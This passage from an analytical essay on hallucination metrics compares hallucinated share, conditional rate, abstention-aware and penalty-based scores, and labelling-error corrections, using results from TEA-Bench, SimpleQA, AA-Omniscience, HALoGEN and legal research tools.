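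The conditional rate is a weighted average of the rates for easy and hard facts. A quarter of X's factual responses contain hard facts, so its rate is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 40 = 13.75 per cent. Depending on the mix, an equally reliable model could score anything from 5 to 40 per cent.

The mix of easy and hard facts can also hide a real difference. Suppose a fourth model, W, hallucinates in none of its responses with easy facts and 35 per cent of those with hard facts, so it is more reliable than X on both. If W gives 20 responses with easy facts and 60 with hard ones, 21 of its 80 factual responses contain hallucinations. Its conditional rate is 26.25 per cent, almost double X's, and its hallucinated share is also higher, at 21 per cent. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which one option is better within every group but worse when the groups are combined.

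### Reversals in TEA-Bench

The two measures rank the models differently in TEA-Bench's results for emotion-oriented users when models have tools. The same three of the nine models have the highest values on both measures, but in opposite orders. The grounded share below is the factual share minus the hallucinated share and is not in the paper. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Factual share | Grounded share | Hallucinated share | Conditional rate |
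|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-plus | 80.42 | 38.65 | 41.77 | 49.68 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.78 | 37.79 | 39.99 | 50.24 |
| Qwen3-next-80B | 53.39 | 16.65 | 36.74 | 63.36 |

In every 100 responses, Qwen-plus gives about 27 more factual ones than Qwen3-next-80B, of which about 22 are grounded and 5 are hallucinated. Qwen3-next-80B is therefore slightly better for an operator who wants users to see as few hallucinations as possible. But a user deciding whether to walk to a café the model has just named would be better off with Qwen-plus, because its factual responses are more likely to be grounded.

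Qwen-plus may be better at grounding what it says, or it may just repeat users' own details more often, as X does compared with Y. Sui and colleagues don't break down the results by kind of fact, so readers can't use their tables to distinguish the two explanations.

Tools have a similar effect on Qwen3-next-80B with these users. With tools, its conditional rate falls from 63.80 to 63.36 per cent, but its hallucinated share rises from 36.35 to 36.74 per cent because the model states facts slightly more often. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Sui and colleagues found that hallucination rates fell for every model with emotion-oriented users. This is correct for the conditional rate, but not for the hallucinated share.

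The two measures also moved in opposite directions after Sui and colleagues further trained Qwen3-14B on dialogues selected for quality. Its hallucinated share over all 81 scenarios rose from 8.57 to 9.12 per cent, while its conditional rate fell from 12.45 to 12.20 per cent. Its factual share grew from 53.89 to 66.32 per cent. Per 100 responses, that is about 12 more grounded factual responses and half a hallucinated one. Most people would probably call this an improvement if users wanted the extra facts, despite the slight rise in hallucinations.

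For the smaller Qwen3-8B, whether the hallucination rate rises or falls after training depends on how it is averaged. The published conditional rate rose from 7.16 to 9.73 per cent, but the ratio of averages fell slightly, from 10.4 to 10.0 per cent. The trained model states facts in 68.65 per cent of its responses, up from 51.95 per cent, so it should have fewer dialogues with no factual responses. If the published rates count those dialogues as zero, part of the apparent rise in hallucination could come from having fewer zeros in the average.

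Sui and colleagues also conclude that training made hallucination worse in unfamiliar scenarios. The trained Qwen3-14B had a conditional rate of 18.89 per cent in the 21 scenarios left out of training. But the paper gives the untrained model's rate only for all 81 scenarios, and the 21 may be harder than the rest. Testing both versions on the same 21 would show whether training raised the rate.

### Why the conditional rate is still useful

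Responses that contain no factual statements lower a model's hallucinated share but don't affect its conditional rate. If model X gave another 100 responses containing only sympathy, its hallucinated share would halve to 5.5 per cent, although its factual statements would be no more trustworthy. Its conditional rate would stay at 13.75 per cent, which is the rate that matters to a user who has just read a factual response from X.

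A study of legal research software shows how much this can matter. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to three commercial tools and GPT-4 in spring 2024. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, and as incomplete if the tool refused, gave an irrelevant answer or cited nothing for its main claims.

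Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on slightly more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. These rates make Practical Law look about as reliable as Lexis+ and much more reliable than Westlaw, but 62 per cent of Practical Law's answers were incomplete, compared with 18 per cent for Lexis+ and 25 per cent for Westlaw. Among the remaining answers, the hallucination rates were about 21 per cent for Lexis+, 44 per cent for Westlaw and nearly half for Practical Law, so a complete answer from Practical Law was about as unreliable as one from Westlaw.

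Practical Law searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, while the other two tools search case law and statutes. Magesh and colleagues give this as the reason for its many incomplete answers. If it answered mainly the questions that those articles covered well, its conditional rate, though already high, understates how often it would hallucinate across all the questions, because the rate leaves out those on which it would have done worst.

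A refusal can also be correct. In 22 of the questions, the user had misunderstood the law, and Magesh and colleagues accepted a refusal as correct if the tool mentioned that it had found no relevant sources. They slightly reworded some other questions to get an answer with factual content. The rewording gives a fuller picture of how the tools answer, but it also gave the researchers some influence over which answers entered the conditional rate.

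### Declining to answer

When every model gets the same questions, we can at least see how many each one leaves unanswered. Amatya and colleagues compared training methods by asking each model 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA and allowing it to decline. We calculated the counts below from their published rates.

| Training method | Attempted | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy on attempted questions |
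|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 188 | 34 | 154 | 18.1% |
| FLAME | 149 | 32 | 117 | 21.5% |
| FactGRPO | 586 | 52 | 534 | 8.9% |
| FAITH | 1,000 | 49 | 951 | 4.9% |

FLAME raised accuracy on attempted questions from 18.1 to 21.5 per cent because the model attempted 39 fewer questions, not because it had learned more facts. It gave 37 fewer wrong answers and two fewer correct ones.

This may still be a benefit. If the model had declined another 39 questions at random, it would have lost about seven correct answers, and its accuracy on attempted questions would have stayed near 18 per cent. The extra refusals seem instead to have fallen mostly on questions it would have got wrong, though with so few correct answers, the difference could be due to chance.

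FactGRPO and FAITH had the opposite effect. Both increased the number of correct answers, but accuracy on attempted questions fell by at least half because the models attempted hundreds more questions. The untrained model might have done just as badly on those questions if it had tried them. The fall in accuracy shows that users would receive many more wrong answers, but it doesn't show that the models know less.

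Two models can also have the same conditional accuracy but give users very different numbers of errors. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, used language models to generate 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research. Each question had two versions, one that included the correct answer and one that replaced it with a wrong answer. Both versions included an option to abstain.

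Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were each right 30.3 per cent of the time when they chose an answer. But Claude Sonnet 5 abstained about half the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 8.4 per cent of the time. Wrong answers therefore made up about 35 per cent of all responses from Claude Sonnet 5 and 64 per cent of those from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The paired versions also help show whether a model abstains when it should. OpenAI's Astra abstained the most and had the highest accuracy when it chose an answer, at 54.0 per cent. It abstained in 74.1 per cent of cases when the correct answer was missing, but also in 63.0 per cent when the correct answer was available. Wilcox and colleagues conclude that an evaluation needs both conditional accuracy and the abstention rate.

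### A "hallucination rate" that excludes correct answers

Some published hallucination rates use a different denominator altogether. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software. The instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. The hallucination rate is:

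wrong / (partly correct + wrong + not attempted)

The rate excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to answer correctly, not how often its answers are wrong.

A model's hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, can differ greatly from the share of its given answers that are wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16 per cent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26 per cent. That rate applies to the other 84 per cent of questions, so the model gave a wrong answer to about 22 per cent of all questions. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39 per cent correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81 per cent, so it gave a wrong answer to about 49 per cent of all questions. If we ignore partly correct answers, 58 per cent of the answers that Claude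 4.5 Haiku gave were wrong, compared with 56 per cent of those that GPT-5 gave. Someone reading an answer from either model therefore had about the same chance of being misled, even though GPT-5's published hallucination rate was about three times as high.

The definition is useful for measuring how often a model declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer, and adding questions that the model answers correctly doesn't lower the rate. A model that answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and the rest wrongly has a rate of 100 per cent, because it never declines. If another model answers 5 per cent correctly and 4 per cent wrongly and declines the rest, its rate is only about 4 per cent, although 44 per cent of the answers it gives are wrong.

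Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use in autumn 2026, keeps this definition. At its maximum setting, Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68 per cent of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 46, so it answers about 22 per cent of questions wrongly. The benchmark divides that 22 per cent by the 32 per cent of questions the model does not answer correctly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69 per cent, even though at most 24 per cent of the answers it gives are wrong.

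TEA-Bench's conditional rate includes correct responses but excludes those without facts, while AA-Omniscience's rate includes refusals but excludes correct answers. The two rates aren't comparable, even though both are called "hallucination rate".

### Reporting both ratios, or standardising

The simplest remedy is to publish the hallucinated share and the conditional rate together. This would show that Y hallucinates less often than X but that a larger proportion of its factual responses contain hallucinations. It would not show that the two models are equally reliable on each kind of fact, because a model that hallucinated in 13.75 per cent of its factual responses regardless of difficulty could have the same results as X. Even a model with the lower figure on both measures may not be more reliable. Z has lower figures than X on both, and X has lower figures on both than W, which is more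 reliable.

A better way to compare models, called *standardisation*, is to calculate the rate separately for each kind of fact and then combine the rates using the same weights for every model. With half the weight on easy facts and half on hard ones, X and Y both score 22.5 per cent. With three quarters on easy facts, both score 13.75 per cent. The ranking no longer depends on the mix of easy and hard facts each model stated.

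The models' ranking can still depend on the weights. A model with rates of 10 per cent on easy facts and 30 per cent on hard ones would do better than X and Y with equal weights (20 against 22.5 per cent) but worse with three quarters of the weight on easy facts (15 against 13.75 per cent). Evaluators should therefore choose weights that reflect the conversations in which people will use the models, and do so before seeing the results.

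Standardisation also can't supply a missing rate. Z never states a hard fact, so its results don't show how accurate it would be if it did. Even when every topic has a rate, models may still choose different kinds of facts within a topic. For example, two models might both discuss parks, but one might name only large, famous parks and the other small local ones.

TEA-Bench already standardises to some extent, because every model faces both types of user and each type appears to get half the weight. This doesn't remove the reversal between Qwen-plus and Qwen3-next-80B, which occurs among emotion-oriented users alone. Also grouping the dialogues by scenario would make the comparison fairer, but each model has only one dialogue per scenario and user type, and some of these dialogues contain few or no factual responses.

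### Comparing models on the same turns

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they study the quality of life of patients who may die during a trial. *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) illustrates it with average quality-of-life scores for a hypothetical drug, where higher scores are better.

| Patients who would | Share of patients | Score if treated | Score if untreated |
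|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Survive only if treated | 40% | 600 | – |
| Survive only if untreated | 20% | – | 800 |
| Die either way | 20% | – | – |

Treated survivors average 700, because twice as many of them come from the group with a score of 600 as from the group with 900. Untreated survivors average 750. The drug therefore seems to lower quality of life, even though it raises the score by 200 points for the patients who would survive with or without it. The average falls because the drug keeps many very ill patients alive.

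In 2002, Frangakis and Rubin introduced *principal stratification* to handle such cases. It groups patients by what would happen to them under each treatment, rather than by what happened under the one they received. A causal effect has to compare the two treatments on the same patients, so the effect on quality of life is well defined only for patients who would survive under either treatment.

When comparing chatbots, each turn in a conversation corresponds to a patient, the choice of model to the treatment, stating a fact to survival, and whether that fact is hallucinated to quality of life. On some turns both models would state a fact, on others only one would, and on the rest neither would. Comparing the models' hallucination rates on factual responses alone is therefore like comparing quality of life between treated and untreated survivors. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause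 framework* describes a common source of distortion in such comparisons, where a factor such as age affects both survival and quality of life. In a conversation, the topic can affect both whether a model states a fact and whether that fact is hallucinated.

The same issue arises in everyday medical questions, such as whether vaccination reduces the risk of long COVID among people who catch the virus. Because vaccination also affects who catches the virus, the people who would be infected if vaccinated differ from those who would be infected if unvaccinated, as *Interpretations of Studies on SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination and Post-acute COVID-19 Sequelae* points out.

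In our example, suppose that whenever Y or Z states a fact, X states the same kind of fact on that turn. X and Y then share 40 turns, half easy and half hard, and both have a rate of 22.5 per cent on those turns. X and Z share 60 easy turns, and both have a rate of 5 per cent. Restricting each comparison to shared turns correctly shows that the models are equally reliable, but it doesn't measure Z's reliability on hard facts.

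Chatbot evaluators have an advantage over doctors, who can never observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* criticises principal stratification because nobody knows which patients belong to the group of interest, and estimating the effect in that group requires assumptions that no experiment can test. An evaluator, by contrast, can give two models the same conversation so far and see whether both state a fact. Responses vary between runs, so it is best to repeat this several times per turn.

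The group can still be small or empty, which is another of that paper's objections. With tools and emotion-oriented users, Qwen3-8B states facts in about 30 per cent of its responses and GPT-4.1-nano in about 40 per cent, so even on identical turns the two might never both state a fact. Qwen-plus states facts in about 80 per cent of its responses and Qwen3-next-80B in about 53 per cent, so both would state facts on between 34 and 53 per cent of shared turns.

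We can't tell from the published averages which of those two models would hallucinate less on the shared turns. Suppose Qwen-plus stated a fact on every turn on which Qwen3-next-80B did. Qwen3-next-80B would have hallucinated on 69 per cent of those turns, while the figure for Qwen-plus could be anywhere from 28 per cent, if its grounded responses fell mostly on shared turns, to 78 per cent, if its hallucinated ones did. Without further assumptions, similar calculations for Rubin's invented drug put its effect anywhere between a loss and a gain of 200 points.

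Rubin recommends narrowing such ranges with information collected about patients before the treatment. In one version of the example, quality of life at the start of the trial identifies the four groups almost perfectly. Measurements taken after treatment are less useful, because the treatment may have affected them. An evaluator who standardises by topic should therefore take the topic from the scenario or the user's last message before the response, not from what the model chose to talk about.

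### When conversations diverge

The user's messages may depend on what the model said earlier, so two TEA-Bench dialogues that start with the same scenario can soon have little in common. By its third turn, one model may be addressing the user's doubts about a café it invented, while the other, which asked a question instead, is responding to an account of a quarrel at work. Matching responses by their position in the dialogue would therefore compare responses to different situations.

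Comparing only first responses avoids this problem if both models receive the same opening message. But users in TEA-Bench begin with only a hint of what is wrong, so many first responses are likely to contain sympathy and questions, leaving few facts to check. The comparison also would not measure how models behave later in a conversation.

Evaluators can instead fix the conversation up to a certain point and have every model write the next response. Luo and colleagues did this in HalluDial by filling the earlier turns with reference replies. Every model then responds to the same turns, so evaluators can compare two models using only the turns on which both state facts.

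The comparison may still depend on which model wrote the conversations. A conversation written by model X may contain topics and details that model Y would never have brought up and therefore handles badly. An evaluator can take half the conversations from each model, have both models continue all of them and report the two halves separately. If the same model does better in both halves, the ranking doesn't depend on which model wrote the conversations.

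Fixed conversations also remove effects that users would notice. A model that tends to repeat its own inventions can't do so, because the earlier turns contain none of them. A model that avoids mistakes by asking what the user wants before suggesting a place gets no credit if the fixed conversation has already reached the suggestion. The evaluator therefore also needs dialogues that develop freely, to measure how often users would encounter a hallucination in practice.

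## Can one score combine how much a model asserts and how often it is wrong?

When the hallucinated share and the conditional rate rank two models in opposite orders, publishing both doesn't settle which model is better. But a leaderboard sorts models by one column, a developer has to pick one version of a model to release, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its own outputs, needs one number per output. Researchers have therefore proposed scores that combine how much a model says with how much of it is wrong. Each of these scores sets how much additional output makes up for a given amount of error, even if its designers never chose that trade-off deliberately.

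### F1@K

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, took F1@K from SAFE, an earlier automatic checker for long answers. Suppose an answer contains T′ claims, of which S are supported. (T′ counts the claims in one answer, whereas T counts the responses in a dialogue.) Then:

precision = S/T′

recall = S/K, capped at 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0 if S = 0

K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. With K = 20, an answer with ten claims, all supported, has a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 50 per cent, so it scores 0.67. An answer with thirty claims, twenty of them supported, scores 0.80. The longer answer scores higher even though it contains ten unsupported claims. With K = 10, the short answer would score 1 and the long one would stay at 0.80.

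Below the cap, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T′ + K). An extra claim always adds 1 to the denominator, but it adds 1 to S only if it is supported. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is above S/(T′ + K), which is half the current score. For the ten-claim answer with K = 20, that threshold is 33 per cent, so a model could raise its expected score by adding claims that are more likely to be wrong than right.

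"Recall" is a loose name here, because nobody lists the facts that a good answer should contain. Song and colleagues set K for each domain to the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers, so a model's score depends on which other models are in the test. Amatya and colleagues rescored the same biographies with values of K taken from different pools of models. The untrained Llama model scored 0.331 with K = 29, the median when they scored a single model, and 0.442 with K = 5, the median for a pool of twelve that included five versions of the very terse FAITH model.

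The six models in that comparison kept the same order on biographies at every K, but FactGRPO's one statistically significant gain over the untrained model disappeared when K rose from 20 to 23. Researchers can make scores comparable by fixing K in advance. Amatya and colleagues set it to 20 for biographies, and FactAlign's developers set it to 100. The choice of K still reflects an opinion about how long an answer should be.

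F1@K gives low scores to models that say almost nothing. FAITH had the highest precision on the biographies but an F1@K of only 0.037, compared with 0.370 for the untrained model. However, F1@K doesn't penalize padding with claims that are true but irrelevant to the prompt. When Amatya and colleagues discounted such claims, the precision of the models that answered at length fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact.

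### A reward for training

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed the reward behind FactGRPO. They had found that training on precision alone produced shorter answers, since a model can state one correct fact far more easily than fifty without a mistake. Their reward for a properly formatted answer is:

S/(1 + T′) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

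The first term is the measure that gave 0.93 to the padded answer about a garden designer. The second rewards detail. The third is meant to discourage answers that are true and detailed but irrelevant, which Chen and colleagues had seen in an early experiment.

The first term favours longer answers at equal precision, and it can also favour a longer answer with much lower precision. An answer with one supported claim scores 1/2, or 0.50, while an answer with twenty claims, eleven of them supported, scores 11/21, or 0.52. The effect of length is strongest for short answers. At 100 per cent precision, adding a second claim raises the term by 0.17, but adding a twenty-first raises it by only 0.002.

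Chen and colleagues report that their trained model's precision rose by an average of 23.1 points across six benchmarks, and that it made 23 per cent more supported statements. The weights matter, though. In the released configuration, λ is 0 and μ is 0.1, so the first term dominates. In the much shorter training run by Amatya and colleagues, an answer's reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims it contained.

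### HALoGEN's utility score

A model can also decline to answer, and whether it should do so depends on the prompt. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, built this into a benchmark of 10,923 prompts in nine tasks. In six tasks the model should answer, for example by writing a biography. In the other three it should decline, for example when a prompt asks about a famous meeting between two people who were never alive at the same time. They define three scores:

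- The *response ratio* is the share of prompts that the model answers.
- The *hallucination score* is the share of unsupported facts in each answer, averaged over the answered prompts.
- The *utility score* is an average over all prompts. If the model should answer, an answer earns its share of supported facts and a refusal earns 0. If the model should decline, a refusal earns 1 and any answer earns 0.

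For tasks that need an answer, utility is the response ratio multiplied by one minus the hallucination score. On biographies, Llama-2 70B had a lower hallucination score than Llama-2 7B (0.34 against 0.51). But it answered only 65 per cent of the prompts, while the 7B model answered 95 per cent, so its utility was lower (0.43 against 0.47).

That result may be unfair to the larger model. A refusal earns the same zero as an entirely false biography, so on these tasks guessing never scores worse than refusing. Utility also doesn't reward detail, since an answer consisting of one correct fact earns the full point. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't measure completeness. Alpaca 7B tied for the highest utility (0.96) on their coding task, which checks only whether the imported software packages exist, although they note that it rarely wrote useful programs.

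### Coverage and risk

Researchers in *selective prediction* study classifiers that may reject a case when their confidence falls below a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of cases the classifier accepts, and *selective risk* is the error rate among them. Multiplying the two gives the share of all cases that the classifier accepts and gets wrong, which Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call *generalised risk*. If stating a fact corresponds to accepting a case, these are familiar ratios:

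| Selective prediction | Dialogues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Factual share | F/T |
| Selective risk | Conditional rate | H/F |
| Generalised risk | Hallucinated share | H/T |

As before, averages over dialogues don't multiply in this way.

Systems can be ranked without combining the two quantities. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) describes the usual choices, which are to set a maximum selective risk and look for the highest coverage, or to set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk. In TEA-Bench's results with tools, a maximum conditional rate of 20 per cent would put GPT-4o-mini first, because it has the highest factual share of the four models that qualify. A maximum of 18 per cent would disqualify it, since its rate is 18.44 per cent. The ranking is easy to explain but can depend on the chosen limit.

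Traub and colleagues consider selective risk right for a patient whose scan the system has already accepted and who wants to know how likely the result is to be wrong. For comparing methods, they prefer generalised risk, because it covers every case that might arrive, including those the system would reject. They calculate generalised risk at every threshold and average the results. Averaging selective risk is more common, but they show that it gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence.

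Four cases with one error illustrate the problem. The classifier first accepts only its most confident case, then the top two, the top three, and finally all four. We average the risk over these four steps.

| The error's place in the confidence order | Average selective risk | Average generalised risk |
|---|---|---|
| First | 52.1% | 25% |
| Second | 27.1% | 18.75% |
| Third | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Fourth | 6.25% | 6.25% |

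Moving the error down one place always lowers the average generalised risk by 6.25 points, but it lowers the average selective risk by anywhere from 8 to 25 points. Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of measuring confidence on six datasets, and the rankings changed on five of the datasets when they averaged generalised risk instead of selective risk.

This argument only partly supports using the hallucinated share as the single score for dialogues. A classifier that rejects every case has a generalised risk of zero. Traub and colleagues' average avoids this problem by including the thresholds at which the same classifier accepts most or all cases. A chatbot in a benchmark like TEA-Bench runs at only one level of assertiveness, so if it never states a fact, its hallucinated share is zero, the best possible score.

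### A stated penalty for errors

Another approach is to charge for errors directly. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. OpenAI found this kind of grading in nine of ten popular benchmarks in 2025. It proposed that the prompt should state a confidence threshold t and the scores that go with it: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a loss of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

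p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 (the paper misprints it as 2) and 9 for 0.9.

Later papers rescale the same rule. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) multiplies every score by 1 − t, so at a threshold of t = 0.75 a correct answer earns 0.25 and a wrong one loses 0.75. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of OpenAI's argument, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. The original rule and both rescaled versions rank models identically at any given threshold.

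OpenAI illustrates the case for penalties with two of its older models on SimpleQA. Out of 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 correctly and 26 wrongly and declined 52, while o4-mini answered 24 correctly and 75 wrongly and declined 1. These are their total scores with different penalties, which are not in OpenAI's comparison:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
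|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | −212 | −651 |

o4-mini wins only if a wrong answer costs less than about 0.04 points, so almost any penalty reverses the ranking. But a model that declined all 100 questions would score 0 and beat both of them at all three penalties. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gives a formula that explains why. On the *Nature* scale, a model's advantage over always abstaining is:

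coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t)

gpt-5-thinking-mini was right in 46 per cent of the answers it gave, so it falls behind a silent model at any threshold above 0.46.

The table applies the penalties after the models have answered, which is a little unfair because a model can't adjust its caution to a penalty it hasn't been given. OpenAI wants the threshold stated in the prompt for this reason, but models may not act on it. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one point, when it should have increased it.

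Moon reports that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' study did abstain more as the threshold rose, though at 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. A penalized score may therefore depend heavily on how the prompt offers the option to abstain, as well as on what the model knows.

### When a reply needs no facts

Except on HALoGEN's three refusal tasks, using these scores means assuming that the user wanted information. Someone who writes that they have failed a driving test may not want any, and then low coverage is not a fault. We apply the scores to the four earlier dialogues anyway to show what happens. If every response should contain facts, HALoGEN's utility becomes the grounded share, (F − H)/T. The score in the last column adds 1 point for each grounded factual response, subtracts 3 for each hallucinated one, and divides the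 total by T.

| Dialogue | Hallucinated share | Grounded share | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one grounded fact, one invented park | 25% | 25% | −0.50 |
| B: mostly facts, two hallucinated responses | 20% | 60% | 0 |
| C: sympathy and questions only | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| D: mostly sympathy, one grounded fact | 0% | 20% | 0.20 |

Dialogue C ties for best on hallucinated share and ranks in the middle with the penalty, but it comes last on grounded share, behind the dialogue with the invented park. F1@K and S/(1 + T′) would also give it the minimum of zero. F1@K has a further problem with text that contains few claims. Song and colleagues found about two verifiable claims per sentence in biographies but only 0.03 in stories. If more than half of the responses in a set of support dialogues contained no claims, the median K would be zero and recall would be undefined.

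Of these scores, penalty scoring adapts best to multi-turn dialogue, because a reply without facts leaves the score unchanged and an invented fact lowers it. But it also rewards facts that nobody needed, so a model could gain a point in every reply by repeating the date of the user's next test.

HALoGEN's split between prompts that need an answer and prompts that don't suggests a remedy. Before seeing the model's reply, an evaluator could label each of the user's messages for whether it calls for a fact. Grounded facts would earn credit only where the message called for them, while hallucinations would lose points anywhere. HALoGEN gives zero to any answer on a refusal task, which would be too strict here, since mentioning a real park two streets away might help someone who hadn't asked for one. The labels would also be debatable. OpenAI's paper points out that "I don't know" is only one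 way to handle uncertainty, alongside hedging, leaving out details and asking a question. In a conversation, a question may be the best reply even to someone who wants a fact.

The third term of Chen and colleagues' reward is easier to adapt, because a judge can prefer a sympathetic reply to a reference reply even if the sympathetic one contains no facts. TEA-Bench already includes ratings of support quality that could serve the same purpose. But adding them to a factual score would let a warm tone make up for an invented address.

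An evaluator ranking two models can avoid choosing a penalty by reporting the penalty at which their order changes. In the earlier comparison, for example, Qwen-plus gave 22 more grounded responses per 100 than Qwen3-next-80B and 5 more hallucinated ones, so it ranks higher unless one hallucinated response does more harm than about 4.4 grounded ones do good. If the users didn't need the extra facts, those 22 responses add no value and Qwen3-next-80B ranks higher at any penalty.

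## How far can labelling errors and small samples move the score?

The calculations so far assume every label is correct. But TEA-Bench's labeller misses about a quarter of hallucinated responses and wrongly flags some grounded ones, and each published score seems to be based on only 162 dialogues. Either problem can reverse the ranking of two models whose rates differ by a few points.

### How well the labeller agrees with people

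Sui and colleagues drew 150 responses at random, and three people labelled 50 each, following the same instructions as the labeller. The labeller's hallucination labels had a precision of 0.8947, an F1 of 0.8226 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.699. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

Recall, the share of hallucinated responses that the labeller catches, follows from the other two scores:

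recall = F1 × precision / (2 × precision − F1) = 0.76

These counts, which are not in the paper, reproduce the published figures:

| | People: hallucinated | People: not hallucinated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller: hallucinated | 51 | 6 | 57 |
| Labeller: not hallucinated | 16 | 77 | 93 |
| Total | 67 | 83 | 150 |

People found 67 hallucinated responses and the labeller found 57. If the people were right, the true number is about 17 per cent higher than the detected one. Each response had only one human label, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would have disagreed.

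The 17 per cent also applies only where hallucinations are as common as in this sample. The labeller's detection rate is 51/67, or 76 per cent, and its false-alarm rate is 6/83, or 7.2 per cent. Missed hallucinations and false alarms cancel out when about 23 per cent of responses are truly hallucinated. Above that level the labeller reports too few hallucinations, and below it too many, which makes good and bad models look more alike than they are. A model that hallucinates in 45 per cent of its responses would score 38 per cent, and one that hallucinates in 10 per cent would score 14 per cent.

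The labeller flagged 38 per cent of responses in the sample as hallucinated, but the published shares average only 27 per cent across the 18 configurations. At 27 per cent, the true number of hallucinations would be about 6 per cent higher than the number detected.

Labelling errors also affect the conversations, because the simulated user voices doubt whenever the labeller flags a response. In the sample, about one flag in ten was wrong, and the labeller missed a quarter of the hallucinations, which would have gone unchallenged. Correcting the labels afterwards can't show how those dialogues would otherwise have continued.

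### Errors in the factual label

For the factual label, precision was 0.9238 and F1 was 0.894, which together imply a recall of 0.87. Kappa was 0.618. People labelled 112 responses as factual. The labeller marked 105 as factual, missing 15 of the 112 and wrongly adding 8.

An error in the hallucination label changes only H, while an error in the factual label changes F, the denominator of the conditional rate, and can change whether a dialogue is counted. In dialogue D of the worked example, (T, F, H) is (5, 1, 0). The table shows how single errors change the scores for all four dialogues, leaving out any dialogue with F = 0. All figures are percentages.

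| Error | Factual share | Hallucinated share | Conditional rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 11.25 | 25 | 27.3 |
| Labeller misses D's only fact: (5, 0, 0) | 32.5 | 11.25 | 37.5 | 30 |
| Labeller calls that fact hallucinated: (5, 1, 1) | 37.5 | 16.25 | 58.3 | 36.4 |
| Labeller sees a grounded fact in C: (6, 1, 0) | 41.7 | 11.25 | 18.75 | 25 |

If the labeller misses D's only fact, D's rate of zero drops out and the average conditional rate rises from 25 to 37.5 per cent, although no hallucination label has changed. Marking a fact in C where there is none adds a dialogue that should not count. The largest jump comes from an error in the hallucination label, which takes D's rate from 0 to 100 per cent. Errors in the factual label affect more of the scores, but they don't always change them by more.

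Both labels can also be wrong for the same response. If the labeller classifies a response as having no factual content, it can't flag a hallucination there. As many as 15 of the 16 missed hallucinations could have arisen this way, but Sui and colleagues don't report the overlap.

Dialogues without facts are especially hard to identify. The labeller found facts in 8 (21 per cent) of the 38 responses in which people found none. If those errors are independent, a dialogue of six responses with no facts has a 24 per cent chance of getting F = 0. Because the sample has only 38 responses, that chance could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 50 per cent. The number of dialogues an evaluator excludes is therefore uncertain too.

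Some imaginary facts come from refusals. In *It's All Training*, statements about the speaker taken from refusals accounted for about 6 per cent of all extracted claims.

### Correcting a judged rate

If an evaluator knows how often a judge errs, it is possible to work backwards to the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the hallucinated share, it becomes:

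true share = (detected share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The subtraction removes false alarms, and the division corrects for both kinds of error. Here are some of TEA-Bench's hallucinated shares, corrected with the error rates from the 150 responses. The corrected figures are not in the paper.

| Model | Tools | Published (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-plus | No | 57.26 | 72.6 |
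| Qwen-plus | Yes | 30.05 | 33.1 |
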